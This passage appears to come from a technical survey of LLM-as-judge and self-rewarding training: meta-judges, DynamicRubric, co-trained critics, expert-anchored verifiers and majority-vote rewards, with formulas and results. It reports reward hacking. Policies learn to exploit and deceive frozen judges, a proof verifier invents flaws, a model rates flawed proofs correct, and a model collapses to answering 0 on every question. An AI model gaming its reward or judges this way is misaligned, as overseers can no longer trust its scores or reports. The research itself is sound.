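Raising every score by the same amount would not have affected the policy, but the scale stops at 5, so two answers that would once have scored 3.5 and 4.5 may now both score close to 5. The judge can then no longer separate them reliably. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on training translation models, calls this score saturation. It found that a judge scoring answers one at a time often gives the maximum score, which leaves GRPO little to learn from.

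Wu and colleagues list saturation as a limitation of their method. Although the rubric awards whole points, the judge began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9. This unplanned change worked against saturation by preserving some distinctions near the top of the scale.

Scores can also cluster at the top because the answers have improved. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* describes this happening with a frozen judge. As the policy learns to meet a fixed rubric, more of its answers satisfy every criterion, so the rubric stops distinguishing between them. Rescoring a stored set of old answers can distinguish this from a judge becoming more lenient, because those scores change only if the judge does.

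### The regress of judges

Training a judge requires a standard of good judging. In meta-rewarding, the meta-judge supplies that standard, but then something has to determine whether the meta-judge is right. A fourth role could compare the meta-judge's verdicts, but its own verdicts would need checking too. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, argues that such chains of monitoring are inevitable when nobody knows the correct answers and nobody wants to simply trust the experts. He proposes using disagreement as an alarm, because if two judges grade the same work differently, at least one of them is wrong, though agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

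A judge can be consistent and still miss changes that should affect its verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges, which scored 0.945 on ignoring changes that should not affect a verdict but only 0.319 on responding to changes that should. For example, they mostly failed to detect when a claim expressed stronger commitment than before.

Wu and colleagues' chain ends at the meta-judge, which relies only on the fixed text of the rubric and whatever tendencies the model has when it compares two pieces of writing. The seed data trained the model to score answers but not to compare judgements, and no later step corrects the comparisons.

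The judge is trained toward these habits too. In round 1, it was trained toward the preferences of a meta-judge that favoured the higher score about two-thirds of the time. In round 2, the meta-judge favoured the higher score almost always, so the standard that produced the training pairs had changed even though the rubric and instructions had not.

### Is it easier to judge a judgement?

The regress would matter less if each level of judging were easier than the one below. A model might then be a poor judge of answers but a good judge of judgements, and with a fixed rubric, two or three levels might be enough. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose a version of this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. People generally find it easier to check work than to produce it, and a critique is itself work, so critiquing a critique should be easier than writing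 one.

Wen and colleagues tested the idea on 32 people with university degrees, using multiple-choice exam questions. On school mathematics, people who solved the problems themselves were right 66.3% of the time. Those who reviewed two earlier solutions reached 82.5%, and those who also saw two reviews of the solutions reached 90.6%, in about the same time per question. Part of this gain comes from seeing more attempts. A majority vote among reviews, with the total effort held equal, reached 86.6%. On an English reading test, the extra level of review had almost no advantage over voting, at 60.9% against 60.8%.

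The language models they tested mostly failed to improve on their own first answers at any level. Two of them, Gemma2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, are fairly close in size to the model Wu and colleagues trained. Given one right and one wrong input, Qwen chose correctly 55.5% of the time at the first level of critique and 52.3% at the third, while Gemma improved from 42.3% to 51.1%. When both inputs were wrong, Qwen recovered the right answer less than 2% of the time at every level, and Gemma's rate fell from 13.6% to 2.7%. Extra levels of critique therefore did little to correct errors that the lower levels shared, which are the errors to expect when one model fills every role.

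Stronger models judge judgements better, though the evidence is slight. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, collected 49 critiques written by judge models, marked each as correct or incorrect, and asked other models to mark them too. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. When the models compared the main points of each critique with those of a human critique of the same answers, accuracy rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. Rating a single critique may be harder than choosing between two judgements, so these figures don't transfer directly to meta-rewarding, but they suggest that judging judgements is not easy for a model without help such as a human critique.

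Wu and colleagues' figures partially support the idea. After the second round of judge training, agreement with humans was 3.4 points higher than before the first, and 2.5 points above the best result of self-rewarding, so the meta-judge evidently provided some useful information. But the first round had lowered agreement by 5.5 points, and the fixed rubric did not prevent the meta-judge from developing an almost complete bias towards high scores. Even if comparing judgements is easier at the start, training can remove that advantage within a single round.

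### Later work puts human evidence at the top

A survey by Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, covers several follow-ups. Trivedi and colleagues had a model write several judgements of the same answer and trained it on the better ones, chosen using known correct scores, a majority vote or a meta-judge. Li and colleagues used several models to score judgements and discarded the weak ones, which raised precision by more than 15% on a benchmark for judges. Ma and colleagues found that pooling the verdicts of many different judges reduced position bias, although overall consistency sometimes fell slightly. Silva and colleagues consider the approach promising but conclude that stacking language models has limited value. The models have similar biases, so a meta-judge mostly checks whether judgements are consistent rather than true.

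Other researchers have used human ratings to train the meta-judge. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a verifier reads mathematical proofs, lists their flaws and gives each proof a score. At first, its training rewarded only the score, so the verifier could earn full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if it invented the flaws it listed. Mathematicians then rated a sample of the verifier's reports, and these ratings were used to train a meta-verifier to check whether the listed flaws were real. The verifier's reward became the product of three terms, for format, score and the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing a flaw now lowered the reward even when the score was right.

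The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. The meta-verifier supplied these ratings, so they are weak evidence on their own. Shao and colleagues also report that, in the last two rounds, repeated verification and meta-verification entirely replaced human labelling of new proofs, and that the labels agreed with expert opinion in spot checks. They agree with Wen and colleagues that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, but their meta-verifier had learned the task from experts.

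Outside mathematics, the anchor is usually a set of written human critiques. Wang and colleagues found that judge models often pick the right answer for bad reasons. Roughly a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique. They trained a separate model, MetaRM, to predict how closely a judge's critique would match a human one, and used its predictions where no human critique existed. MetaRM became outdated as the judge trained, so they kept updating it on the examples with human critiques.

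*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the meta-judge in two. One part lists the points that a good critique of the given answers should cover, and the other checks which of those points the judge's critique got right, missed or got wrong. Both parts first learn from human critiques, which accompany 12,000 of the 60,000 training examples. The judge is rewarded for its critique only if it also picked the answer that the preference label marks as better. While the judge trains, the list-writing part keeps learning, but the checking part stays fixed so that it applies the same standard throughout. The resulting judges did better on seven benchmarks than judges trained on preference labels alone.

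## Separate judges updated together with the policy

A judge with its own weights changes only when developers train it, so they can choose when to update it, which answers to train it on, and what evidence to check its judgments against. Updating takes extra computation, and scores from different stages of training can't be compared because the judge's standard is no longer fixed. Developers update it anyway so that it stays reliable as the policy's answers change.

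### How a fixed judge falls behind

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against frozen judges and also had a stronger "gold-standard" model score the answers. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, most policies reached the maximum training score while their gold-standard scores eventually fell. When the judges reasoned first, both scores rose, but the policies had learned to deceive the gold-standard judge as well.

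Those policies exploited their judges, and the experiment does not show whether updating the judges would have helped. A more direct comparison comes from Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without an answer key. The model writes many solutions to each problem, and the share that agree on one answer determines what happens next:

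- If at least 60% agree, the majority answer becomes the label. It trains the model as a generator of solutions and also as a verifier, which checks a proposed answer by substituting it back into the problem.
- If fewer than 40% agree, the verifier checks each of the five most common answers eight times. The label is the most common answer that passes more than half of its checks. If none does, the model skips the problem.
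- In between, the majority answer trains the generator, and the verifier plays no part.

Easy problems thus train the verifier, which then helps label the hard ones. When the researchers stopped updating the verifier, its error rate climbed above 35% and results fell on all five benchmarks compared. On AIME 2025, the model solved 9.8% of problems in a single attempt, compared with 18.2% with updates. Given 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 28.8% instead of 47.0%, and so did worse than before any training, when it solved 31.6%.

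This is good evidence that the verifier has to keep learning, but weaker evidence about separate judges, because the generator and verifier share weights. Li and colleagues also do not make clear whether the frozen verifier was a stored copy of the original model or the current model without its verification training. In the second case, the verifier would still have changed whenever the generator did. The updated verifier's labels all came from the model's own votes and checks, with nothing external to correct them. That can work in mathematics, where most answers that win a large majority are correct, but open-ended writing has no single answer to vote on.

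### DynamicRubric

Once most of a policy's answers meet a fixed rubric's criteria, the rubric no longer distinguishes between them. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*, show why this slows training. If a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ moves from answer $y_j$ to answer $y_i$, the expected score changes by $\varepsilon$ times the difference between their scores. When the scores are equal, this shift leaves the expected score unchanged.

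Their method, DynamicRubric, splits the judge into two models. A rubric generator reads the prompt and a set of answers from the current policy, then writes yes/no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. A frozen verifier checks every answer against every criterion. If $v_m(y)$ is 1 when answer $y$ meets criterion $m$ and 0 when it does not, and $w_m$ is the weight of that criterion, the score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

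$$E(x,y\mid C) = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, v_m(y)}{\sum_m w_m}.$$

The formula includes the set of answers $C$ because the criteria depend on it. So the same answer can get a different score alongside different answers, even if no weights have changed.

The policy and the rubric generator start as separate copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy, held fixed, writes eight answers to each prompt.
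2. GRPO trains the rubric generator on these sets of answers.
3. The generator is then held fixed while GRPO trains the policy on its scores. The policy keeps writing new answers, and the generator writes a new rubric for each set.

In the second step, the generator maximises an objective with two terms:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\,[R_{\text{disc}}] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,[R_{\text{anchor}}].$$

The first term rewards criteria that tell the current answers apart. If $\bar v_m$ is the share of answers that meet criterion $m$, then

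$$R_{\text{disc}} = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, \bar v_m (1-\bar v_m)}{\sum_m w_m}.$$

A criterion that all eight answers meet contributes nothing. One that a single answer meets contributes about 0.11 before weighting, and one that splits the answers four against four contributes the maximum, 0.25. This term prevents the rubric from filling up with criteria that every answer satisfies. But turning every yes into a no reverses the ranking without changing $R_{\text{disc}}$, and a trivial difference in style can contribute as much as a real difference in quality.

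The anchor term supplies the direction. For each prompt, the training data includes a second list of answers, already ranked from best to worst. The generator writes its rubric after seeing only the policy's answers, and the verifier then applies that rubric to the ranked list. If $S_i$ is the score of the answer in place $i$, the reward is

$$R_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_{i<j} \frac{\log \sigma(S_i - S_j)}{(j-i)\,2^{\,i-1}}.$$

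Each term in the sum grows when the better-ranked answer scores higher. The denominator gives the most weight to pairs of answers near the top of the list. The first and second answers have a weight of 1 as a pair, first and third have 1/2, second and third also have 1/2, and sixth and seventh have 1/32. The generator never sees the ranked answers, so it cannot tailor its criteria to them. It has to write criteria for the policy's answers that also work on others.

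The ranked answers come from Nectar, a public dataset with seven answers to each prompt. Wang, Su and colleagues do not describe the rankings as human, and their citation for Nectar is a project on learning from AI feedback, so the anchor is probably another language model's judgement. That judgement still comes from outside the loop, but any bias in it would pass into the rubrics.

### Did updating the judge help?

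DynamicRubric produced better policies than larger judges that did not change. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 according to two outside judges.

| What supplied the policy's reward | Judged by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Judged by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original Qwen3-8B) | 38.5% | 22.7% |
| Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter reward model | 35.2% | 23.0% |
| Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model | 50.6% | 40.2% |
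| Rubrics written from the prompt alone by a 235-billion-parameter model | 58.5% | 54.1% |
| DynamicRubric | 67.1% | 67.1% |

Nemotron ranked answers more accurately than the trained DynamicRubric judge on four of six test sets, but the policy trained with Nemotron hardly improved or got worse, depending on the evaluator. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted how well a judge could train a policy.

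The outside judges in the table are also language models, but there is some evidence of other kinds. The policies improved on mathematics, science and coding tests with known answers, although their training used only open-ended tasks. Tencent also tested a model trained this way in WeChat's search function. The model increased total searches and the time people spent, and Tencent then deployed it to all users. The company withheld the size of these effects.

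In these comparisons, DynamicRubric's generator has three advantages at once. It sees the answers before writing its criteria, it has been trained to write them, and its training uses the current policy's answers. To isolate the third, Wang, Su and colleagues ran a second round of training two ways. Training the generator further on the improved policy's answers made it a better judge, while training it further on the original policy's answers could make it worse. The improved policy then gained more on all four writing and conversation benchmarks with the updated generator than with the previous one, though the previous one still produced some gains.

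In one example from the paper, two answers estimate the angular momentum of a hurricane, and one relies on an implausibly high rotation speed. The untrained generator's criteria were whether each answer showed its reasoning, used the right formula and repeated the chosen letter five times as instructed, and both answers scored 15 points. After two rounds of training, its criteria included whether each answer derived the rotation from wind speed and radius, and the better answer scored 53 points and the other 24.

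Several of the new criteria still check only whether an answer mentions something, such as its value for the mass. The generator is prompted to avoid criteria that need outside factual knowledge to check, so a policy could learn to include the expected details without getting them right. The researchers acknowledge that policies may learn to satisfy rubrics in ways people would not value, and that repeated optimisation can amplify the blind spots of the generator and verifier.

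### How much does the anchor do?

The researchers removed each term in turn and measured the judge's average accuracy on six sets of ranked answers. Accuracy was 58.1% with both terms, 52.7% without the term that separates answers, and 56.9% without the anchor. The scoring counts ties as errors, which favours the separating term. Even so, removing the anchor lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, a small loss given that the anchor is the only part of the objective that distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

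The likely explanation is that the generator has other information about which answers are good. It starts as a capable language model that already associates some features with good answers, and its prompt instructs it to write criteria for which "yes" means good. The anchor may correct a standard of quality that the generator mostly has from the start.

That sense of quality could decline over time without the test showing it, because the test covered one stage of judge training on answers from one policy and measured only the judge. Without an anchor, small errors in one round could affect the policy whose answers train the next judge, but the experiment did not continue that far. The researchers also did not vary $\lambda$, the weight of the anchor. They standardised each of the two rewards within its group of rubrics, then added them with $\lambda$ set to 1.

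They also prove that increasing the two terms raises a lower bound on the score gap between truly better and worse answers. The proof assumes that a judge that ranks the anchor answers well also makes fewer mistakes on the policy's own answers. This assumption becomes less certain as the policy's answers grow less like the anchor answers, so a fixed anchor set can become outdated, much as a fixed judge does. The WeChat production system refreshes its anchor data for later rounds.

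Other developers also train the criteria that the judge applies. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes EvoRubrics, which trains a rubric generator jointly with the policy, and two methods that alternate between training a rubric generator and training the judge that applies its rubrics. It also lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, whose training uses explicit criteria for success, tool use and evaluation both to create training data and to optimise the policy. For Baichuan-M2, a medical model with its own rubric generator, the paper notes that medical records, conversations and rubric standards still determine what the evaluator learns to reward.

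### Anchoring to a frozen model

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, co-trained a critic that gives advice instead of scores. The critic writes four critiques of the same answer, and the policy (the "actor" of the title) revises the answer once for each. A frozen model, gpt-oss-120B, then rates each critique and its revision together from 1 to 10, based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the policy followed it and whether that aspect of the answer improved. These ratings train the critic. The policy then learns by DPO from pairs in which the revision was better than the original answer, according to a judge that does not see the critique.

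The critic is updated because the usefulness of its advice depends on which policy receives it. Replacing a small critic with a larger one produced critiques that looked better on their own, but the same policy's revisions hardly improved on average. Critics trained for other, smaller models also helped an 8-billion-parameter policy less than a critic trained for that policy.

The policy initially scored 72.33 on WritingBench, compared with 75.96 after training with a frozen critic and 76.72 after three rounds of alternating critic and policy updates. Three annotators compared the two trained policies on 50 prompts, and the majority favoured the co-trained version on 36 and the frozen-critic version on 5. However, the co-trained version also drew each new batch of answer pairs from the improved policy, while the frozen-critic version used one large batch from the original policy. Some of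 the gain may therefore come from the newer answer pairs rather than from updating the critic.

Because the scoring model never changes, this method keeps a fixed standard while the advice adapts. But a policy can learn to exploit a fixed standard. Liu and colleagues used the same scoring model as their gold standard, and their policies learned to exploit it. Three rounds of DPO put much less optimization pressure on the scoring model than their long reinforcement learning runs did, and the annotators' preferences suggest that the improvement was real, but more rounds could lead the policy to exploit it too.

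### Anchoring to human experts

VeriFine, a system from NVIDIA, requests human help when the judge seems to have reached its limits. In *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used it to train a driving model that explains its decisions. A large model, Claude Opus 5, scores these explanations against a rubric, and a small judge learns to imitate it so that scoring is fast enough for reinforcement learning.

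A second judge, which has human-written reference explanations to compare against, monitors progress on a fixed set of 2,134 driving scenes. The system tracks how much the policy has recently improved on this set, and also the gap

$$G_t = |\Delta R_t - \Delta P_t|,$$

where $\Delta R_t$ is the change in the training judge's score and $\Delta P_t$ the change in the monitored performance. A large gap can mean that the training score is rising without a matching improvement, which is the warning sign for self-approval too. When progress stalls and verification becomes the obstacle, experts score a selection of cases on which the judge was uncertain or inconsistent. An AI agent proposes changes to the rubric and returns the remaining disagreements to the experts, who can correct the judge, clarify a criterion or revise their own scores.

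The first judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.72 on the first set of test cases, but at only 0.07 on a later set. After recalibration, the correlation on the later set was 0.74. The researchers chose the later cases for their difficulty, so the drop reflects both the harder scenes and any change in the policy's behaviour. They fixed the test labels in advance and kept them out of the recalibration, so the experts could not have inflated the recovery by revising their scores.

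Better judges also led to better policies. On the monitoring judge's 100-point scale, the original policy scored 60.56, and the policies trained with the first, second and third versions of the judge scored 67.30, 70.59 and 71.61. Each policy started from the same original model and had the same training budget, so the later gains did not come from longer training. Better data did contribute, since the judge also selects the training examples. Scores from the final training judge rose more, from 68.05 to 83.13. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to this judge giving more credit to safe alternatives that differ from what the human driver did, though a policy that had learned to exploit some of the judge's weaknesses would produce the same pattern.

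### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

The proof-writing model DeepSeekMath-V2 does judge its own work, but its own score is not its reward. Shao and colleagues found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to declare the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found errors. They therefore trained the model to predict the verifier's assessment. Proofs receive 0, 0.5 or 1. If the verifier gives a proof the score $s$ and the model gives it $s'$, the reward for a correctly formatted answer is

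$$R = 0.76\, s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ rates whether the model's written analysis of its proof is sound.

If the analysis is as sound as its score allows, a model that writes a worthless proof and rates it as worthless receives a reward of 0.24, while one that rates the same proof as perfect receives nothing. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. The reward is therefore higher for acknowledging an error than for hiding it, and highest for correcting it. In plain self-rewarding, a generous verdict directly raises the reward.

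This arrangement only works if the verifier is right, and the verifier is not fully independent of the proof writer. In each iteration, the proof writer starts from the verifier's weights. From the second iteration on, the verifier starts from a model that can both write and verify proofs. The two are trained separately, but their weights have a common origin, so they may miss the same errors.

The automatic labels used for new proofs in the last two iterations could preserve such blind spots. A proof gets full marks if repeated checks find no genuine flaw, so a proof with an error that the verifier always misses becomes a training example of a correct proof. The final results suggest that such errors did not dominate. Mathematicians who graded the model's best proofs found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 of 120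 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

### Who updates the judge, and against what

| System | Who or what updates the judge | Data for the update | External anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen judges (Liu and colleagues) | Nobody, once policy training starts | None | A gold-standard model, which labelled the judges' training data |
| Co-updated verifier (Li and colleagues) | The same training run that updates the generator, through shared weights | The model's own answers, with labels from majority votes and the verifier's checks | None |
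| DynamicRubric (Wang, Su and colleagues) | GRPO, before each stage of policy training | Current policy answers | Ranked answers from Nectar |
| Actor-conditioned critic (Kim and colleagues) | GRPO, before each policy update | Critiques of current policy answers, with the resulting revisions | A frozen gpt-oss-120B |
| VeriFine (Zhou and colleagues) | Human experts and an AI agent, when progress stalls | Policy outputs that the judge finds hard to score | Human scores and human-written reference explanations |
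| DeepSeekMath-V2 (Shao and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning, at the start of each iteration | Expert-scored proofs, then new proofs from the model | Expert scores, with only automatic labels for new proofs in the last two iterations |

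## The mathematics of rewarding what the model already prefers

Without an external anchor, training on self-generated rewards can draw only on the model's existing preferences and on how each update changes the next scores. We have no formula for predicting how a prompted judge will change, but if an answer's reward is the log of the probability the model assigns to it, we can calculate the result of every round.

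### Log-probability as a reward

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses this case. In round $t$, the reward for answer $y$ is $r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y\mid x)$, so the answers that the model was already likely to write score highest. The next policy maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\log \pi_t(y\mid x)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

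Here $\beta$ divides the penalty, whereas in the usual objective it multiplies it, so a larger $\beta$ now allows a larger step. As in the derivation of DPO, the solution is the reference probability times an exponential of the reward. The exponential is $e^{\beta \log \pi_t} = \pi_t^{\beta}$, which gives

$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t \cdot \pi_t^{\beta} \;=\; \pi_t^{\,1+\beta}.$$

Each round raises every probability to the power $1+\beta$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is called sharpening, because likely answers become likelier and unlikely ones rarer. After $T$ rounds,

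$$\pi_T \;\propto\; \pi_0^{\,(1+\beta)^T}.$$

Now suppose the judge is frozen at the start, so the reward is $\log \pi_0$ in every round. Each round then multiplies the policy by $\pi_0^{\beta}$, so after $T$ rounds $\pi_T \propto \pi_0^{\,1+\beta T}$. The exponent grows linearly in $T$, rather than exponentially as it does with the moving judge.

Take a question with three possible answers, which the model gives with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let $\beta$ be 1.

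| Round | Exponent, moving judge | Probabilities | Exponent, frozen judge | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 1 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.658, 0.237, 0.105 | 2 | 0.658, 0.237, 0.105 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.866, 0.112, 0.022 | 3 | 0.781, 0.169, 0.050 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.983, 0.017, 0.001 | 4 | 0.866, 0.112, 0.022 |

If the first answer is correct, three rounds raise accuracy from 50% to 98.3% with the moving judge and to 86.6% with the frozen one. If the second answer is correct, accuracy falls from 30% to 1.7% with the moving judge and to 11.2% with the frozen one. The model's average score for its own answers doesn't depend on which answer is correct. With the moving judge, it rises from −1.03 to −0.09, where 0 is the maximum. If the second answer is correct, this increase is self-approval, since accuracy falls as the score rises.

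In this example, the moving judge speeds up training but does not change the result. The frozen judge takes seven rounds to reach the probabilities that the moving judge reaches in three. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 never changes their order, so the judge's scores spread apart while its ranking stays the same. Training converges to a fixed point with all the probability on the initial favourite.

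A prompted judge need not behave this way, because its verdict does not depend only on how likely the answer is. In the SCIR experiments, prompted verdicts and DPO's implicit reward disagreed on about half of all pairs. An update that makes an answer more likely may raise or lower the judge's verdict on it, so the ranking can reverse between rounds. Training with a judge that is updated alongside the policy can therefore produce a different policy than training with a frozen one.

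Log-probability also has its own weakness, because it scores exact wordings. Suppose a model reaches one conclusion 60% of the time, in twenty equally likely wordings, and another 40% of the time, always in the same words. Each wording of the first conclusion has a probability of 3%. One round with $\beta = 1$ reduces the first conclusion's share from 60% to about 10%.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

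The formula assumes that every update reaches the exact optimum. In practice the model learns from a limited number of sampled answer pairs, $n$ per round, and *Why Self-Rewarding Works* asks how reliable the process then is. Its central quantity is the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the policy's likeliest answer to prompt $x$. In the example, it is 2 at the start and 1.02 after three rounds with the moving judge. For long answers it can be enormous. If the likeliest token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 positions, $\kappa$ is about 38,000.

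The first theorem concerns a single round. An update counts as a failure on a prompt if the new policy's likeliest answer has a probability of at most 1/2. Above that threshold, always choosing the likeliest next token is certain to produce the likeliest full answer, and below it this can go wrong. The theorem states that there are hard cases where any self-rewarding algorithm fails on a share of prompts of at least roughly

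$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose between. In such cases, one round is unreliable unless $n$ is much larger than $\kappa_0$. This is a worst-case result, and an ordinary model may do better.

The second theorem covers $T$ rounds. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, and with high probability,

$$\mathbb{P}_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{cn}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{cn})^{T-1}}}\,\right).$$

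The left side is the share of prompts on which the final policy's probability is not yet concentrated on its favourite answer. On the right, $c$ is the lowest probability that any policy from round 0 to round $T$ gives its favourite on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite and its closest rival. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data halves it. The second term in the brackets contains the starting model's influence and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The paper presents this decay as the reason self-rewarding works, since repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model that would make a single round fail.

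The paper's definitions weaken that explanation. Because $c$ covers the starting model as well, $\kappa_0$ cannot be larger than $1/c$, and the fading term never exceeds the constant term. Additional rounds can therefore tighten the bound by at most a factor of two. Defining $c$ over the later rounds alone would allow the fading term to exceed the constant term, but the theorem would then assume that the first update had already made the model reasonably confident on every prompt.

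The theorem also assumes that the available policies include the exact optimum, that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero, and that $\beta$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Here $\beta$ must mean the strength of the penalty, as it does in the paper's training loss, because with the meaning it has in the objective above, such a small $\beta$ would leave the policy almost unchanged. (The two meanings give the same update only at $\beta = 1$, the value in the example.) Each round then raises the probabilities to a power of order $\sqrt{n}$ or more. With 10,000 pairs that power is about 100, enough to take the three-answer example to near certainty in one round. The guarantee therefore applies to updates that move almost all the probability to the most likely answer, which is far stronger sharpening than in the table.

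Most importantly, the theorem does not refer to a correct answer. It guarantees that the policy will concentrate on $y_T^*$, which is defined as the policy's own preferred answer. If the second answer in the example is correct, ending with 98.3% of the probability on the wrong one still satisfies the theorem. The paper acknowledges that the early rounds do not aim at any external preference, yet it calls the result a safeguard against model collapse. Researchers who work on majority-vote rewards use "collapse" to mean this same outcome, where nearly all the probability ends up on one answer.

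### Rewarding the majority answer

Majority-vote training suits questions with a short final answer, such as mathematics problems. Zuo and colleagues introduced the best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in 2025. The model writes a group of solutions to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Solutions that end in that answer receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. The vote counts all wordings of an answer together, which removes the problem with exact wordings. The judge still changes during training, because the next vote uses solutions from the updated model.

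In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove that training on the majority reward drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer to a question, $y^*$, to 1. If $y^*$ is wrong, the policy earns full reward for a wrong answer. When groups are large, $y^*$ wins nearly every vote, and each win makes it more likely, so the next vote is more lopsided.

The limit of 1 holds only without a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a fixed reference model and a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the optimum multiplies the favourite's odds by $e^{1/\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ were 1, a favourite that starts at 50% would stop at 73%. But TTRL sets $\lambda$ to 0.001, which *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) estimates is far too weak to prevent collapse.

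Experiments show the same pattern. Shafayat and colleagues reported in 2025 that long training on majority votes can end in collapse, where the model's answers agree with each other but are wrong. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on majority votes for problems from the AIME 2024 competition. The share of solutions that agreed with the majority reached its ceiling much faster than in training on the correct answers, and accuracy levelled off soon afterwards, at around step 125. Across three mathematics benchmarks, majority-vote training raised average accuracy from 33.2% to 51.6%, compared with 78.7% for training on the correct answers. The last figure is an upper limit, not a fair comparison, because the model trained on the answers to the test questions.

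*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards, and its results improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer to every question, and because all its solutions agreed, each received the full reward of 1. Its reasoning was often still sound. It correctly calculated a mass of 68.4 grams for a question about dissolving sucrose in water, and derived the right formula for one about the top speed of a wheel, but answered 0 to both. Zhang, Yao and colleagues had warned of this shortcut a year earlier.

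The single-question proposition cannot explain this result. It predicts that the model will settle on its initial favourite answer to each question, and 0 is an unlikely favourite for the mass of sucrose in a solution. The more likely explanation is that all the questions share one set of weights, so rewarding a final answer of 0 on some questions makes it more common on others, where it may then begin to win votes. Once every solution ends in 0, all the rewards are equal and give GRPO no training signal. Labels produced by the original model before training would have given answers of 0 almost no reward, so the moving judge probably changed the outcome of training, not just its speed.

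### Why wrong votes can still give useful updates

Majority-vote training nevertheless often improves models, sometimes on questions where the majority was wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation that also depends on shared weights. Each training step adds up the updates from a batch of questions. In the batches they examined, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, so a wrong label has little effect on its own question. The effect of many wrong labels depends on whether their errors push the weights in a common direction.

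Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ questions in a batch have wrong labels. If the resulting errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their sum grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon B}$. The useful contributions to the update share a direction, so their sum grows in proportion to $B$, and the errors become negligible in a large enough batch, however common they are. If the errors share a direction, their sum also grows in proportion to $B$, and a larger batch does not help.

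Random errors in a yes-or-no reward illustrate the first case. If each reward $r$ flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) \;=\; \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r.$$

Subtracting the group average removes the constant $\varepsilon$. The expected update keeps its direction and shrinks by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the expected update is 40% of its original size.

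Wilson and colleagues compared this with errors that follow a rule. They reversed the rewards of the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, then measured how well the resulting update agreed with the one from correct labels. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, apart from sampling error, and a negative value means the resulting update points partly against the correct one.

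| Share of rewards reversed | Reversed at random | Reversed according to length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

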